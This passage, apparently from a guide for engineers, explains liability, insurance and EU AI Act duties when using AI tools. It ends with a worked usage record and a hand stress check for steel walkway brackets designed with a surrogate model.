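Professional discipline and civil liability are separate. In NSPE's case, the client caught the errors and nobody was hurt, but the engineer had still acted unethically. PEGNL warns that engineers cannot use software as a defence in disciplinary proceedings, but leaves legal liability to the courts.

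Few cases about AI have reached the English courts. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published its final Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement does not bind judges, but Mishcon de Reya predicts in *AI and liability* (2026) that they will find it persuasive.

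Professionals must use reasonable skill and care, including when they use AI. According to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a professional could be negligent for choosing an unsuitable model, failing to investigate it properly, or failing to test its outputs. A professional could also be liable for *not* using AI where a competent colleague would have. Whittaker belonged to the expert group that supported the drafting of the statement.

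The standard of care depends on the profession, the task and the situation, and the court will need expert evidence about it. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains this for medical claims. Professional guidance can form part of the court's assessment, so an engineer who ignores it may have to explain why.

Mondaq summarises the more specific advice in the earlier draft of the statement. Using a new or untested supplier's system for client work without investigating it properly would probably be a breach of duty. Professionals should understand the AI sufficiently and be able to explain to the client, at least in broad terms, how it will work. Telling the client about the AI does not excuse poor work.

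The supplier may share the liability. Whittaker reports that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model usually won't be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. The maker of a stress surrogate is therefore more exposed than the maker of a chatbot that wrote a beam calculation. But businesses can largely allocate these risks by contract. Suppose a bracket fails, the claim is €2 million, and the licence limits the supplier's liability to the annual fee of €30,000. If the limit holds, the engineering firm and its insurer must cover the remaining €1.97 million. The limit does not reduce what the firm owes an injured person, who never agreed to the licence.

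According to Mishcon de Reya, the final statement adds that if a supplier and an engineering firm both breached their duties and contributed to one accident, the injured person may not have to prove that either breach alone would have caused it. A user who ignores a known hazard may also receive less compensation. By the same reasoning, a firm that knew its surrogate underestimated stress in thin walls, and used it there anyway, might recover less from the supplier. An employer can't pass on its duty to provide a safe system of work, and is likely to be liable if AI causes harm that this duty should have prevented, even if the employer was not negligent in allowing the AI to be used.

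English law imposes strict liability for defective products, so a claimant need not prove fault. A metal bracket counts as a product, and its manufacturer could be strictly liable for a defect caused by a surrogate's error. Software alone is unlikely to count under the present law, though the Law Commission plans to review this.

A firm's insurance may not cover every claim that arises from its use of learned tools. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. Design errors usually fall under professional liability policies, whose wording varies. An exclusion for "generative AI" might apply to a script written by a language model but not to a surrogate model that predicts stress, while an exclusion for "artificial intelligence" might apply to both. A firm should give its insurer a list of its learned tools and get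 a written answer on whether each use is covered. The firm is still liable for any claim the policy excludes and has to pay it from its own funds.

### What the EU AI Act requires suppliers to disclose

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to provide instructions that cover much of what an engineer needs to know. The instructions must include the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the supplier found in testing, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also include information about the training and test data.

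The EU has postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as safety components in the management of water, gas or electricity supply. The later date applies to AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, such as some machinery.

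Most design tools will fall outside both groups. A surrogate that helps an engineer choose the thickness of a pump housing is used only during design and is not a safety component of the pump. A network that monitors the pump and shuts it down when the pressure becomes dangerous could well be high-risk, even if the same supplier sells both.

Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had separate duties, including giving technical information to companies that build the models into their own AI systems. An engineer using a chat window doesn't receive this information, but can ask a firm that sells an analysis agent to pass on the relevant parts.

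For an ordinary design tool, the purchase contract is usually the engineer's best way to get the information. A company can copy the Article 13 list into the contract and add requirements for notice of every version change and the right to keep the tested version until a project ends. If the supplier won't agree, the company can still use the tool where another method fully checks the output.

### A completed record

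The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors asks engineers to keep their calculations, drawings, AI inputs and AI outputs as evidence of responsible charge (*Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, 2025). Engineers and Geoscientists BC requires engineers to keep such records for at least ten years after a project ends. It wants the same documentation for an AI-generated result as for one the engineer calculated, but accepts that help with grammar may need none. A useful record also gives the reasons for each decision, so that a later investigator doesn't have to reconstruct them.

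The following record is for an invented firm designing 60 steel brackets to support a maintenance walkway. The firm wants to use the surrogate from the earlier examples to choose the brackets' wall thickness.

| Entry | Completed record |
|---|---|
| **Tool** | Bracket stress surrogate, version 3.2, on the firm's own computer. The project archive holds the weights, settings and all inputs and outputs. |
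| **Use** | Choosing the wall thickness of 60 brackets under a walkway 6 m above a factory floor. High risk: the output influences safety-critical parts. |
| **Limits** | One grade of steel, steady loads of 1–20 kN, walls of 2–10 mm. For walls of at least 6 mm, no underestimate above 5% in 150 tests (95% upper limit 2%). For thinner walls, 6 in 50 tests (upper limit 22%). No evidence on welds or fatigue. |
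| **Failure modes** | Underestimates the peak stress at corners of thin walls by up to 25%, without a warning. |
| **Impacts** | Technicians on the walkway and workers below could die. A bracket could break the first time it carries its full load. The firm can replace brackets before the walkway opens. |
| **Supplier withheld** | The training shapes and mesh settings. The firm therefore tested the tool itself and will check results by a method that doesn't use the supplier's simulator. |
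| **Decision** | RESTRICTED. The surrogate may choose the thickness of walls of at least 6 mm. Engineers will design thinner walls by finite element analysis. |
| **Conditions** | A second engineer calculates each peak stress by hand without seeing the prediction. Results must agree within 10%, and both must be below 220 MPa. Conventional calculations cover welds and fatigue on all 60 brackets. The firm loads the walkway to 1.25 times its design load before opening. |
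| **Approval ends** | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the tool, steel or supplier's simulator changes, or if anyone finds an underestimate above 5% in a wall of at least 6 mm. |
| **Signed** | Name, licence number and date of the responsible engineer; name and date of the second engineer. |

In this project, 48 brackets have walls of at least 6 mm. The tests leave room for a failure rate of 2%, or about one of the 48, so the firm checks each one by hand. In one bracket, a load of 8 kN acts 250 mm from the support on an upright plate 8 mm thick and 120 mm deep. The bending moment M is 2,000,000 N·mm, and the plate's resistance to bending is

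Z = 8 × 120² / 6 = 19,200 mm³.

A handbook gives a factor K of 1.6 for the extra stress at the corner, so the peak stress is

σ = K × M / Z = 1.6 × 2,000,000 / 19,200 ≈ 167 MPa.

The surrogate predicted 161 MPa, about 3% lower, so the bracket passes.

Even with the restriction, the firm saves a worthwhile amount of time. If a hand calculation takes an hour and a finite element analysis takes six, the stress checks take 120 hours (48 × 1 + 12 × 6), compared with 360 hours for analysing all 60 brackets conventionally.

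The firm has to apply the restriction again whenever the design changes. If the client asks for a lighter walkway and a designer thins a bracket's wall from 6 mm to 5 mm, that bracket needs a finite element analysis, even if the surrogate still predicts a comfortable margin.
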